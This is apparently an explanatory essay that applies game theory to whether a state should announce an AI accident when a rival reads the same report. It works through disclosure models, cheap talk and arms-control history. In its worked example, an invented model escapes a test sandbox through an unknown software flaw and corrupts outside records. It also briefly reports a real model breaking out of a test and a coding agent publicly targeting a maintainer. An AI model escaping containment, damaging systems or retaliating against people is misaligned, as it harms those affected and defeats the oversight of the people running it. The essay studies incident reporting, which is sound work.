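# Announcing an AI accident when a rival reads the same warning

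## One warning, two readers: the problem and a worked example

An AI accident occurs when an AI system causes harm that the people running it did not intend. Airlines and software companies have long shared reports of their failures so that others can avoid them, and researchers have proposed doing the same for AI. This is harder between states because nobody can control who reads a public report. A report that helps one government protect its hospitals may help another work out how advanced the reporting state's AI is, or how to break into the laboratory that built it.

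The problem has three parties. The *announcing state* is where the accident happened, and it chooses whether and how to report it. The term applies even if that state stays silent. Its *neighbours* are the states, firms and publics, near or far, that can protect themselves if warned. Its *rival* is a competing state that reads the same report and can use it against the announcing state.

The announcing state can publish everything, publish a shortened version, tell the neighbours in private, or keep quiet. It can also warn the rival on purpose, through a channel such as the one between the United States and China. Which option it prefers depends on how its readers will react, which depends on what they infer from its words or its silence. Game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on other people's decisions, offers a way to analyse this problem.

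### An invented accident

A laboratory in the announcing state is testing an unreleased model in a sandbox, a computing environment isolated from the internet. The model finds a previously unknown flaw in a file-transfer program that organisations in dozens of countries use, and escapes through it. It corrupts records on outside systems for nine hours before an engineer notices the traffic and cuts the connection.

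The owners of those systems see that their records are ruined but don't know why. The laboratory knows the cause and tells its government. Meanwhile, every other copy of the program still has the flaw, and the next AI system to find it may do more damage.

This scenario and the numbers that come later are invented, but the scenario is plausible. In July 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke out of a test and into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, as Willison recounts in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* (2026). LawAI, a legal institute, noted in a commentary that OpenAI might have had no legal duty to disclose the incident.

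This section assumes that the announcing state has a free choice, since rules for when to escalate an AI incident internationally are still being drafted. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) tests its criteria on ten incidents and gives verdicts such as "alert", "escalate" and "discard". One incident rated "alert" involved a coding agent that researched and publicly targeted a software maintainer who had rejected its contribution.

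### Protective content and strategic content

A full report on the invented accident would contain facts of quite different kinds.

| Fact in the report | Use to the neighbours | Use to the rival |
|---|---|---|
| What the corrupted records look like | Find the damage and restore backups | Almost none |
| Switching off the file-transfer program stops the damage | Switch it off | Almost none |
| The model found the flaw unaided in under an hour | Little | Estimate how far ahead the laboratory is |
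| The sandbox shared a password with the laboratory's other servers | Little | Plan a break-in |
| The exact flaw in the program | Repair it | Attack whoever has not repaired it |
| The instructions and tools that led the model to break out | Test other models for the same behaviour | Draw the same ability out of its own models |

*Protective content* is the part of a report that helps its readers avoid harm. *Strategic content* is the part that reveals the announcing state's capabilities or security weaknesses. What the corrupted records look like is purely protective, and the shared password is almost purely strategic. If every fact were like one of these, the announcing state could easily publish the protective facts and withhold the strategic ones.

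Some proposals for AI reporting rest on roughly that hope. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) recommends "differential disclosure", under which a developer's incident report describes the observed hazardous use but omits the model's architecture, training methods, computing power and data. This works well for the top half of the table, because a neighbour can switch off a program without knowing how the model was trained.

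The last two rows are harder because the same words help both readers. A neighbour cannot repair a flaw without knowing what it is. Publishing only the repair does not help much, because an attacker can compare the old and repaired versions of a program to see what changed. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) treats this comparison as a standard second route to an attack. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) states without qualification that every disclosure of a software flaw that helps defenders also informs attackers. Its evidence comes from Project Glasswing, in which a few large US firms received a frontier model that Chinese and Russian firms could not use. Relative to Chinese firms, those with access more than doubled the flaws they disclosed within six months, so there is now much more information available that can help both defenders and attackers.

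The instructions that led the model to break out raise the same difficulty in a form specific to AI. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (2025), on exchanges between government AI safety institutes, points out that evaluators often need special methods to bring out a model's dangerous abilities, and that anyone who learns those methods can misuse a model with them. It adds that work that makes a system safer also tends to make it more reliable, and therefore more useful to a competitor. A leading state has reason to worry about this even when there has been no accident. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) lists risks of working with a rival on safety, including that the rival may improve its capabilities relative to the leader's and that sensitive facts about strategic technology may come out.

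Two small games in *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (Mattsson, Berker and colleagues, 2026) show how much depends on the split. In both, an adviser knows a fact but can only announce it publicly, so a defender and an attacker both hear it. In one game, a treasure lies in one of two places, and each player picks a place to search. A player who alone picks correctly takes the whole treasure; otherwise they share it equally. Without advice, each player expects half. If the adviser could tell only the defender, she would expect three quarters. When the adviser announces the location publicly, both players go there and each gets half. The information helps both players equally, so publishing it gains the defender nothing.

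In the other game, one of four equally likely facts is true. Two of the facts help only the defender choose well, and the other two help only the attacker. If an adviser always publishes the truth, the defender averages one half, because the attacker's facts cancel what she gains from her own. If the adviser publishes only the facts that help the defender and gives the same blank message in the other two cases, she averages three quarters and the attacker learns nothing he can use. The game illustrates the argument for shortened reports, which succeeds here because no fact is useful to both sides.

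Mattsson and colleagues' setup differs from an accident in one respect. Their adviser has no secrets of its own and simply wants the defender to do well, whereas the announcing state is protecting itself as well as its neighbours and may be the rival's main target.

### What readers can check, and what they infer

Whether a warning does any good also depends on whether readers have grounds to believe it. Game theorists separate two extreme cases.

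*Verifiable disclosure* is a report that the sender can withhold but cannot falsify, because readers can check it. *Persuasion with Verifiable Information* (2025) formalizes a message as a set of possibilities and lets the sender choose any set that includes the true one. The sender can therefore be vague without lying. If an AI model broke into the systems, the announcing state could say "either a person or an AI model broke into these systems", but it could not say "a person did".

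*Cheap talk* is a statement that costs nothing to make and that nobody can check. In *Communication games between managers and market*, a set of lecture notes on company disclosure, Jiang describes the cost of a lie as infinite under verifiable disclosure and zero under cheap talk. The standard model, which Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel published in 1982 and which Jiang works through, shows why cheap talk is often useful anyway.

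A sender knows a number between 0 and 1, such as the severity of a danger, and wants the reader to respond a little more strongly than the reader would choose to. The sender cannot credibly report the exact number, because the reader knows the sender would inflate it. A rough statement can still be credible. If the sender wants a response 0.1 higher than the reader does, the most it can credibly convey is whether the severity is below or above 0.3. (A sender at exactly 0.3 wants a response of 0.4. The reader responds to "below" with 0.15 and to "above" with 0.65, which are equally far from 0.4, so that sender has no preference between the two words.) Once the gap between the responses they want reaches 0.25, the sender can convey nothing.

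Most real reports fall between the two cases, which *Covert learning and disclosure* (2023) treats as opposite ends of one spectrum. For example, a sender may be able to prove which broad class a fact belongs to but not the fact itself. In another arrangement, the sender has a trusted certifier and can either let the certifier report the whole truth or prevent any report.

In the invented accident, the flaw is almost fully verifiable because any neighbour that runs the file-transfer program can test its own copy. Only those who can inspect the laboratory can verify a promise that it has since fixed its sandbox. The announcing state can hardly ever prove that no accident happened, because a concealed accident looks the same from outside as an ordinary quiet month.

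Readers who receive no report therefore have to guess, and a good guess considers what the sender would have done. An *equilibrium* is a stable outcome in which each party does the best it can given what the others do, and readers' beliefs match the sender's actual behaviour. In a *separating equilibrium*, different facts lead to different messages, so readers learn the truth. In a *pooling equilibrium*, the sender sends the same message whatever the facts, so readers learn nothing from it.

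A firm can reveal information by staying silent. Orhun (2011), in *Voluntary Disclosure with a Potential Competitor*, models a firm that knows the demand in its market and its own costs, while a competitor considers whether to enter. Entry is most attractive to the competitor when demand and the firm's costs are both high. Firms of every other type disclose so that the competitor doesn't mistake them for that type. Only the firm with high demand and high costs stays silent, so the competitor can infer its type from its silence. Orhun calls this outcome fully revealing.

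### Where the models come from

No published model appears to combine a state that has had an AI accident, neighbours that a report would protect, and a rival that reads it, though several come close. Mattsson and colleagues model one public message with two readers, but the sender is an AI system giving advice, and nothing has gone wrong. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race* has two competing laboratories and no third party to protect. Each laboratory holds private evidence of danger and decides whether to show it to the other. Each has reason to suspect that the other is exaggerating, and a warning carries most weight when the laboratory receiving it is close to being able to verify the evidence itself.

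Models of rivalry between states also leave out the neighbours. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) concerns a state that wants to convince one rival that it would not abuse a decisive advantage in AI, so that the rival does not attack first. *Uncertainty Information and Risk in International Technology Races* (2024) examines what happens when states in a technology race learn each other's capabilities. States compete less if they discover a wide gap, but cut safety drastically to win if they discover a narrow one, so a rival's knowledge does not always do harm. In work on software, Landolt and colleagues study a laboratory whose decision about when to release a model equips both a defender and an attacker, but they do not consider accidents.

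The models therefore have to come from other fields: company disclosure in finance and accounting, the handling of software flaws in computer security, and signalling between governments in international relations. Finance researchers have studied the two-reader problem the longest. Jiang's notes cite a 1994 paper by Frank Gigler about a manager who would like investors to hear good news and competitors to hear bad news. Nobody built any of these models for AI accidents, so each one has to be adapted.

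### The decision rule

Three quantities settle whether the announcing state reports.

Let b be the value that the state places on protecting its neighbours, which will normally be less than what the neighbours gain. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), an early call for sharing AI incidents, explains why in the case of companies: the organisation that shares an incident bears the downsides, while the benefits spread to everyone who learns from it. A state that trades with its neighbours, or wants their warnings in return, will count part of their gain as its own, but is unlikely to count all of it.

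Let C be the *exploitation cost*, the state's loss when the rival acts on the report. Finance researchers call this a proprietary cost. Darrough (1993), in *Disclosure Policy and Competition*, describes a firm that must weigh the benefits of disclosure against the harm it suffers when other market participants use its public statements to their own advantage.

Such costs can keep people quiet. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), on incident reports for AI agents, says that fear of exposing intellectual property can lead to under-reporting, and cites the trouble over verifying the Biological Weapons Convention. It also gives a counterexample from European aviation, where the law requires both reporting and the removal of identifying details. It's not clear how well that remedy would work for AI. An airline can be hard to identify among hundreds of others, but only a handful of laboratories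 could have built the model in the invented accident. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* acknowledges that anonymity may fail when readers can infer the developer from a report's contents.

Finally, let L be the state's expected loss to the rival if the state stays silent. A suspicious rival may still act on a guess, so L is the chance that it does, multiplied by the damage the action would do.

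A state that reports ends up with b − C. A state that stays silent ends up with −L. It therefore announces if b − C is at least −L, which is the same as saying

b ≥ C − L.

The right-hand side is the part of the exploitation cost that the state would have avoided by staying silent. The state should weigh only this part against its neighbours' safety. If the rival is going to attack anyway, C and L are equal, and even a small concern for the neighbours is enough to justify the warning.

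### The base case

Suppose that a warning spares the neighbours a loss of 10, in arbitrary units, and that the announcing state counts 30% of this as its own gain, so b = 3. An accident happens in 20% of periods. Half of accidents expose a weakness in the state's systems, and the state loses C = 5 by reporting one of these. The other half expose nothing that the rival can use, so C = 0. The state must either report in full or say nothing. Readers can check any report, but the state cannot prove that a period had no accident.

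The rival can spend 1 on an attempt to exploit a weakness. It gains 4 if a weakness exists and nothing otherwise. If the rival thinks the chance of a weakness is p, its expected gain is 4p, so it makes the attempt only if 4p is greater than 1, or p is above 1/4.

| What happened | Share of periods | State's result if it announces | State's result if silent | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No accident | 80% | Nothing to announce | 0 | Silence |
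| Accident that exposes no weakness | 10% | 3 − 0 = 3 | 0 | Announce |
| Accident that exposes a weakness | 10% | 3 − 5 = −2 | 0 | Silence |

The zeros in the "silent" column are correct only if the rival does not attack after silence, which holds in this example. Out of a hundred periods, the state announces a harmless accident in ten, conceals an accident in another ten, and has no accident in the remaining eighty. A rival that hears nothing therefore puts the chance of a weakness at 10/90, or 1/9. An attack would gain it 4/9 on average, less than the 1 it would give up by attacking. It holds back, so L is 0 and the rule's condition, that 3 be at least 5, is not met.

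This outcome is therefore an equilibrium, and with these numbers it is the only one. The state always does better to announce a harmless accident, so silence never hides one. Even if the rival assumes that the state hides every revealing accident, its estimate cannot rise above 1/9. The result lies between separating and pooling because the state announces harmless accidents but stays silent about revealing ones, which the rival cannot distinguish from periods in which nothing happened.

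If the state announced a revealing accident, the neighbours would save 10 and the state would lose 5, a joint gain of 5. (The state's b of 3 is the value it places on those same 10 units, so adding it would count them twice.) A payment of 3 from the neighbours would be enough to change the state's mind, and they would gladly pay it if they knew there had been such an accident. They don't know, because they can't tell a month with an unannounced revealing accident from a quiet one.

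The result depends on the numbers, which are only illustrative. A state would announce everything if it counted half of its neighbours' loss, making b = 5, or if its own loss from exploitation fell to 3. The example also assumes that a weakness exists only when an accident has exposed one, but real laboratories have weaknesses all the time. A rival that took this into account would start from a higher estimate of the chance that a weakness exists.

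The quiet periods matter most, because the state hides behind them. Another of Mattsson and colleagues' games shows what can happen without them. A defender is equally likely to be strong or weak. An attacker who cannot tell which makes a minor attack, and the defender's payoff is 2. If a well-meaning adviser knows the defender's strength and can prove it, the adviser will always speak up for a strong defender, and the attacker then stays away. Silence therefore reveals a weak defender, and the attacker responds with a major attack. The strong defender now gets 3 and the weak one −10, so the possibility of honest disclosure lowers the defender's average payoff from 2 to −3.5.

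The base case moves in that direction as accidents become more common. If accidents happened in 40% of periods, silence would put the rival's estimate of the chance of a weakness at exactly 1/4. Suppose instead that they happen in half of all periods, and that the state loses the same 5 from an attack on a hidden weakness as from an attack after a report. If the state hid every revealing accident, the chance of a weakness after silence would be 1/3, so the rival would attack and the state would have done better to announce. If the state announced every revealing accident, silence would mean that none had happened, so the rival would not attack after silence and the state would do better to hide the next accident.

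Neither policy is stable, and the equilibrium is mixed. The state hides two in three of its revealing accidents, which keeps the rival's estimate at 1/4. The rival attacks after 40% of silences, which makes L equal to 2 and C − L equal to 3. The neighbours then get a warning after one in three revealing accidents.

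## The case for expecting silence: the rival gains too much from the report

In the base case, the announcing state can hide a revealing accident because the rival doesn't know that anything has happened. People who expect silence claim more broadly that a state will often keep quiet even when its readers know it has something to report, because a report would help the rival more than silence would. Accounting researchers have studied the commercial version of this claim since the early 1980s, with a firm in place of the announcing state, investors in place of its neighbours, and a competitor in place of the rival.

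### A fixed cost of speaking

That research began from a result that seems to rule out silence. Suppose a firm can prove its value at no cost, and investors know this. Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, illustrates the result with students whose grade averages are spread evenly from 2.0 to 4.0. If only students with at least 3.8 reveal their grades, people will assume that a silent student has about 2.9, the average of everyone else. Students between 2.9 and 3.8 then do better by revealing theirs. Once they do, people will assume that a silent student has about 2.45, so the next group reveals theirs, and so on until nobody has a reason to hide. Economists call this *unravelling*.

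Robert Verrecchia showed in 1983 that unravelling stops partway if disclosure costs something. The firm in his model pays a fixed cost whenever it discloses, whatever the news is. The cost could be an auditor's fee, but in *Essays on Disclosure* (2001) Verrecchia says the most compelling example is the loss from giving away proprietary information.

Suppose that the firm's value is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and that the firm discloses any value above some threshold T. Investors who hear nothing know that the value lies between 0 and T, so they price the firm at the average, T/2. A firm worth exactly T must be indifferent between the two choices:

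T − c = T/2, so T = 2c.

If the disclosure cost c is 0.2, firms disclose values above 0.4. A firm worth 0.5 keeps 0.3 after paying the cost, more than the 0.2 investors pay for a silent firm. A firm worth 0.3 would keep only 0.1, so it stays silent. Once c reaches 0.5, no firm discloses, as Suijs (1999) notes in *Costly Disclosures in a Voluntary Disclosure Model with an Opponent*.

Investors in this model know that silent firms are worth less, and on average they pay the right price for them. A firm below the threshold still stays silent because speaking would not raise its price by enough to cover the cost of doing so.

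A state warns its neighbours to protect them, not to raise its own price, so its threshold for warning differs from a firm's. A silent firm still earns T/2, whereas a silent state gets no protective benefit. If the state valued its neighbours' safety as its own, it would therefore warn whenever the benefit exceeded c, giving a threshold of 0.2 instead of 0.4. But the state counts only part of its neighbours' gain, while the firm keeps all of its price. In the base case the state counts 30% of the gain, so the gain has to exceed 2/3 to justify a warning at c of 0.2. At that share, the state never warns if c is above 0.3.

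The pressure to speak also differs between firms and states. When investors suspect a silent firm, their suspicion alone hurts it by lowering its share price. Neighbours' suspicion harms a silent state only if they retaliate, and it doesn't tell them which program to switch off.

If the exploitation cost is fixed, the state still gives the warnings that matter most and withholds the minor ones. Silence becomes much more likely if the cost rises with the importance of the news. *Voluntary Disclosure when Private Information and Proprietary Costs are Jointly Determined* (Verrecchia, Kim and Taylor, 2020) studies firms that lose more from disclosure the more private information they have. Serious AI accidents may well be similar. A model that escapes through an unknown flaw in a popular program endangers many more systems than a chatbot's error does, and a report on it reveals more about the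 laboratory that built it. In the base case, the exploitation cost is half of what the neighbours gain. If that proportion held for every accident, a state that counted 30% of the neighbours' gain would stay silent about all of them, however large.

Silence need not be permanent. In *Verrecchia (1983)*, a set of slides on the original paper, Zhu points out that a proprietary cost can shrink over time, which lowers the threshold for disclosure. For example, a laboratory that has changed its passwords loses less by describing how it used to store them. The state in the base case would announce the accident once the exploitation cost had fallen far enough, if the warning was still worth as much, but by then the next AI system may already have found the flaw.

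### A cost that depends on an opponent

A fixed cost is a crude way to model a rival, because a rival can choose whether to act. Wagenhofer (1990), in *Voluntary disclosure with a strategic opponent*, modeled that choice. Investors and an opponent, which might be a competitor, read the same disclosure. The opponent takes an action that harms the firm if it believes the firm's value is at or above some level. Disclosure costs the firm nothing unless the opponent takes that action.

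Full disclosure is always an equilibrium in this model, which counts against expecting silence. If readers expect every firm to disclose, the model allows them to assume the worst about a firm that unexpectedly stays silent, so no firm gains by hiding. Total silence is never an equilibrium, because some firm can always get more than the average price by proving its value.

Partial disclosure is sometimes also an equilibrium. Suppose again that values are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and that the opponent acts if it expects a value of at least 0.7. Its action costs the firm 0.5. In one equilibrium, firms stay silent if their value is below 0.4 or between 0.7 and 0.9. The average value of a silent firm is 0.4, so investors pay that price and the opponent stays away.

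| Firm's value | Result if it discloses | Result if silent | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | Silence |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | Disclose |
| 0.8 | 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 | 0.4 | Silence |
| 0.95 | 0.95 − 0.5 = 0.45 | 0.4 | Disclose |

The firm worth 0.8 stays silent to hide from the opponent, which works only because poor firms are silent too. Suijs explains that an opponent who hears nothing cannot tell whether the firm has bad news or is avoiding an attack. In the base case, quiet months also make silence ambiguous.

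This equilibrium also exists only if the opponent can do the firm real harm. If the opponent's action reduced the firm's payoff by only 0.1, a firm worth 0.7 would stay silent only if it got more than 0.6 by doing so, and silent firms are never worth that much on average. Full disclosure would then be the only equilibrium.

Suijs combined the two models and found that any fixed cost of disclosure, however small, rules out full disclosure. Even if readers assume the worst about silent firms, the firms with the least to gain from disclosing prefer to avoid the cost. Some combinations of the opponent's threshold for acting and the damage it does now produce total silence. With a disclosure cost of 0.1, for example, no firm need disclose if the opponent acts when the expected value is above a threshold between 0.5 and 0.6 and does damage of at least 0.4. A state's report on an AI accident would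 certainly have some fixed cost, at least the time that engineers and intelligence officers spend checking the text.

Disclosure also depends on how firms compete. Darrough found that firms that compete by choosing how much to produce disclose nearly all their private news about demand, while firms that compete on price seldom disclose private news about costs if their products are close substitutes. Nobody has established which of these a contest between AI powers resembles. Verrecchia concedes that results in this literature are "highly sensitive to specific modeling assumptions", and gives an example in which a competitor's response replaces the fixed cost and the firm discloses everything. The models therefore show that silence can be rational, but not that it is the usual outcome.

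### What people do in a laboratory

*Voluntary Disclosure under Imperfect Competition* (Ackert, Church and Sankar, 1998), written for the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, tested these ideas on 96 students. In each of 12 sessions, four students played managers and four played competitors. The pairs changed in each of the 16 rounds. A manager usually learned the cost of making one unit, which was equally likely to be 2, 4 or 6. The manager decided how much to produce and then sent the competitor either the true cost or a question mark. A manager who hadn't learned the cost could send only the question mark. After reading the message, the competitor decided how much to produce, and the price fell as their combined output rose.

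In half the sessions, the cost applied to both firms. A low shared cost is good news, but a competitor who hears it will produce more and push the price down, so the theory predicts that managers will hide a cost of 2 and reveal 4 and 6. In the other sessions, the cost applied only to the manager's own firm. A low cost then discourages the competitor, so the theory predicts that managers will reveal 2 and 4 and hide 6.

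| Cost the manager learned | Disclosed when both firms shared the cost | Disclosed when the cost was the manager's own |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33% | 47% |
| 4 | 57% | 52% |
| 6 | 81% | 42% |

Managers withheld news about shared costs selectively, much as the theory predicts. Competitors produced 0.66 units more after hearing of a cost of 2 than after silence, and 0.51 units fewer after hearing of a cost of 6, so managers had reason to be selective. Managers showed no reliable pattern in disclosing their own costs, and competitors did not respond to that news. Ackert and colleagues suggest that managers may have decided that disclosure made no difference.

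The shared cost is a fair analogue for the parts of an accident report that are equally useful to anyone, such as the instructions that led the model to break out. When news about the shared cost would have encouraged the competitor, managers in the experiment withheld it two times in three.

In some sessions, everyone knew that the manager was informed. Competitors could not mistake silence for ignorance, so the theory predicts full disclosure. Managers disclosed only 38% of the time, less often than when competitors were unsure whether the manager was informed. This supports the case for silence where the theory supports it least, but Ackert and colleagues had no explanation for it. Only four sessions were run this way, and the players were students who earned about $25 each. Ackert and colleagues also report a 1995 experiment by Ronald King and David Wallin, which added investors and an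 opponent that followed a fixed rule. Its results fitted Wagenhofer's partial disclosure better than full disclosure.

### States that would not be inspected

The closest argument about governments concerns arms control. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) ask why rival states so seldom agree to limit their weapons, although both would save money. In their model, one state might arm in secret, and the other might respond by attacking or building its own weapons. If the first state lets the second monitor it, the second can detect cheating more easily but may also learn where the first is weak.

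An agreement therefore needs monitoring that reveals enough to reassure the monitoring state, but not so much that this state would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the agreement. Sometimes no level of monitoring meets both conditions. Coe and Vaynman prove that if monitoring revealed only whether each state was complying, the two states would always reach an agreement, however tempting it was to cheat. They count voluntary reports as monitoring and observe that a reader may infer facts from them that the reporting state did not intend to disclose.

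The severity of the problem depends on what other secrets are close to the thing being inspected. It is severe for an AI laboratory because the logs that explain an accident are probably kept close to its strongest unreleased models and the defences around them.

In 1932, for example, the British Admiralty objected to inspections that could have verified limits on land and air forces. Some of Britain's stocks of war material had become dangerously low, and the Admiralty wrote that Britain could accept this risk only because of "the facts remaining unknown to other countries". Part of the worry was that inspections would give France reason to doubt Britain's guarantee against a German attack. An AI accident report could embarrass a state in front of allies in the same way, so the state may not want even its neighbours to read strategic content.

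States can ease the problem by finding a narrower way to check. In talks on intermediate-range nuclear missiles in the 1980s, the United States proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then concluded that it could not accept such inspections itself. The two sides agreed after American officials devised a sensor that showed whether a missile leaving a factory was of the banned type without revealing how the permitted ones worked.

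Coe and Vaynman estimate that the arms races they examined account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries, so the reluctance they describe is important. But it applies differently to AI accidents. The state that monitors an arms agreement gains reassurance and can offer something in return, whereas a rival that reads an accident report owes the announcing state nothing, which makes reporting less attractive. On the other hand, inspectors look for what they want to know, while an announcing state writes its own report and can leave things out. A report therefore exposes much less than an inspection, and someone reasoning from the history of arms control would probably overestimate how often states will keep quiet about accidents.

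### When the rival already knows of the accident

Iraq under Saddam Hussein shows that secrecy can harm the state that practises it. Iraq had suspended its weapons of mass destruction programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. Coe and Vaynman attribute this to fear for the regime's survival. The office that had concealed the weapons programmes also ran Saddam's personal security, and the United States was supporting attempts to overthrow him. Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence that Iraq still had something to hide, and the United States invaded in 2003.

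The main objection to the case for silence is that a rival can infer the weakness from the silence itself. Suppose the rival in the worked example learns from its own intelligence that an accident has happened. It knows that the state always announces harmless accidents, so it can conclude that this one exposed a weakness. If the rival then attacks and the state loses the full 5, the state ends up with −5 if it stayed silent and −2 if it announced. C and L are equal in this case, and the state should announce.

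Darrough finds that firms, too, have trouble hiding something once a competitor suspects there is something to hide. If nothing else mattered, silence would make sense only while an accident was secret.

The reply is that the rival can learn from silence that a weakness exists, but not how to use it. In the invented accident, the rival might infer that the laboratory's sandbox had failed, but it would not learn that the sandbox shared a password with the laboratory's other servers.

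If a rival without the details can do damage of only 1, silence leaves the state with −1, which is better than the −2 it gets by announcing. In the decision rule, C − L is 4, which exceeds the state's benefit of 3.

| What the rival knows | State's result if it announces | State's result if silent | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the accident | −2 | 0 | Silence |
| That there was an accident, and it can do full damage without a report | −2 | −5 | Announce |
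| That there was an accident, but it can do little damage without a report | −2 | −1 | Silence |

The state should stay silent as long as the expected damage without a report is below 2. If a successful blind attack does the full damage of 5, this means a success rate below 40%. On the base case's figures, the rival won't attack at all if it expects to succeed less than a quarter of the time, and silence then does the state no harm.

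A state could also adopt a rule of never commenting on any accident. Secrecy laws can work like this, since they apply before anyone knows what an accident will reveal. Darrough finds that some firms would like to commit to silence in advance, but usually disclose if they haven't. Under a no-comment rule, a rival that knows of an accident puts the chance of a weakness at only 1/2, so a blind attack must work more than half the time to be worth trying. The state in the example would be worse off under the rule, because it would save at most 2 on each revealing accident and give up a benefit of 3 on each harmless one. A state that counted only 10% of its neighbours' loss would give up 1 to save as much as 2.5, so the rule suits states that care little about their neighbours.

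The reply works less well for facts about capability. An attacker needs the details of a weakness, but a competitor can learn a lot just from knowing that something is possible. *The Effects of Disclosure Regulation of an Innovative Firm* distinguishes two consequences of disclosing an innovation. Learning that the firm is efficient discourages the competitor, but using some of the disclosed knowledge makes the competitor more efficient. A state that stays silent can withhold the knowledge, but it can do little to stop a rival from inferring the laboratory's capability if the rival has already worked out that the laboratory's model escaped by finding an unknown flaw.

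Even for weaknesses, the reply holds only if they are hard to find without the report. The model in the invented accident found its flaw unaided in under an hour. A rival with a similar model might find the flaw more than 40% of the time without reading any report, in which case the announcing state would do better to warn its neighbours.

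## The case that a listening rival can make a warning believable

So far the rival has only been a reason for the announcing state to say less. In the models behind that view, readers can check whatever a firm or state reports, so they always believe it. In the first hours of an AI accident, getting others to believe the warning may be the main difficulty. Suppose that the laboratory in the invented accident searches its logs to learn whether the model copied itself onto outside machines before the engineer cut the connection. The hazard is still spreading if it did, and the fault is contained if it didn't. Neighbours cannot read the logs, so anything the state says about them is cheap talk. Neighbours who suspect the state of exaggerating the danger, or of playing it down, will ignore what it says.

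When a rival hears the same statement, it changes what the speaker stands to gain or lose by lying. Farrell and Gibbons (1989), in *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences*, worked out when this makes a speaker honest and when it has the opposite effect.

### Two possible facts and two audiences

In their model, a sender learns which of two facts is true. Everyone else knows only the probability, π, that it is the first. The sender makes a statement, which is cheap talk, and each audience then picks one of two actions. Each audience wants to take the first action if the first fact is true and the second action if the second is. Neither audience cares what the other does.

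In an AI accident, the first fact is a spreading hazard and the second is a contained fault. The neighbour protects itself if it believes the hazard is spreading, and otherwise carries on as usual. The rival exploits the accident if it believes the hazard is spreading, because a spreading hazard leaves the laboratory's defences in disorder, and otherwise holds back.

Four numbers describe the announcing state's interests. Each is the state's gain when an audience takes the action that suits the truth instead of the wrong one.

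| | Hazard spreading | Fault contained |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbour | v1: it protects itself | v2: it carries on |
| Rival | w1: it exploits | w2: it holds back |

Suppose the state talks only to the neighbour, and the neighbour believes it. Telling the truth earns the state v1 or v2, depending on what has happened, and lying earns 0. The state will therefore be honest in both situations only if neither v1 nor v2 is negative. If one of them is negative, the state would lie in that situation, and the neighbour, knowing this, learns nothing from the statement. Likewise, honest talk with the rival alone requires that neither w1 nor w2 is negative.

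In public, one statement moves both audiences, so the state adds up its results. Honest public talk is possible if

v1 + w1 ≥ 0 and v2 + w2 ≥ 0.

It follows directly that a sender that would be honest with each audience alone will also be honest with both together, because two non-negative numbers cannot have a negative sum. This is Farrell and Gibbons's first proposition. The reverse is not true, because a large positive number can outweigh a small negative one. They call it *discipline* when one audience's presence makes honest talk with the other possible, and *subversion* when it makes honest talk impossible. There are five cases.

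| Case | Honest talk in private | Honest talk in public |
|---|---|---|
| Full communication | With both audiences | Yes |
| One-sided discipline | With one audience only | Yes |
| Mutual discipline | With neither | Yes |
| Subversion | With one audience only | No |
| No communication | With neither | No |

The first public condition restates the decision rule from the worked example. The benefit b is v1, the exploitation cost C is −w1, and L is zero because a rival that believed a false all-clear would hold back. The second condition, which is new, requires the state to be willing to admit when a fault is contained, because readers learn nothing from a warning the state would issue either way.

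### Three accidents

The three accidents below have invented figures. In each of them, a lie that both audiences believe earns the state 0.

| v1, v2 | w1, w2 | Honesty if spreading | Honesty if contained | Case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 1 | −3, 2 | 4 − 3 = 1 | 1 + 2 = 3 | One-sided discipline |
| 4, 1 | −6, 2 | 4 − 6 = −2 | 1 + 2 = 3 | Subversion |
| 4, −1 | −3, 2 | 4 − 3 = 1 | −1 + 2 = 1 | Mutual discipline |

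With the first set of figures, the state wants the neighbour to know the truth. It gains 4 if the neighbour protects itself from a spreading hazard, and 1 if the neighbour avoids a needless shutdown that would interrupt trade. It always wants the rival to hold back, so if it spoke to the rival alone, it would say the fault was contained whatever had happened, and the rival would ignore it. *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* (2025) reaches a similar result for two opposed groups. When private talk is free and leaves no public record, every sender wants the other side to cooperate, so the messages convey nothing, even over many rounds. A false public all-clear would also leave the neighbour unprotected. The state would lose 4 from the neighbour to avoid losing 3 from the rival, so it tells the truth and the rival can believe it.

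With the second set, the state loses 6 from exploitation. It would now give an all-clear while the hazard was spreading, because doing so would lose it 4 but save it 6. The neighbour can therefore no longer trust anything the state says in public, though the state could still tell it the truth in private. The same is true in the base case, where the benefit is 3 and the loss from exploitation is 5.

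Farrell and Gibbons illustrate both outcomes with a firm that addresses investors and a possible competitor. The firm always wants to keep the competitor out of its market, so the competitor would not believe what the firm told it in private. The firm's public statements are honest if raising money matters more to it than keeping the competitor out, but if the reverse is true, investors learn nothing from them.

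The rival's presence does not help the neighbour in either of these accidents, because the neighbour would have believed a private message anyway. It helps only with the third set of figures, where v2 is −1. Here the state would like its neighbour to take precautions even when the fault is contained, perhaps because the neighbour pays for the precautions while the state would take the blame if an all-clear proved wrong. The state would therefore always raise the alarm if only the neighbour were listening, and always give the all-clear if only the rival were, so neither would believe it. In public, a false alarm gains the state 1 from the neighbour's extra caution but loses it 2 by provoking the rival, and a false all-clear saves it 3 with the rival but loses it 4 with the neighbour. Both audiences can believe a public message because either lie would leave the state worse off.

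This works only if the rival is moderately dangerous. Suppose that an attack does the state the same damage, D, whether the hazard is spreading or contained. Given the third state's interests in its neighbour, public honesty requires D to be between 1 and 4. A rival that would do less damage is too weak to deter a false alarm, and one that would do more also deters true alarms. An attack would probably do less damage if the hazard were contained, which narrows the range. If it did half as much, D for a spreading hazard would have to be at least 2.

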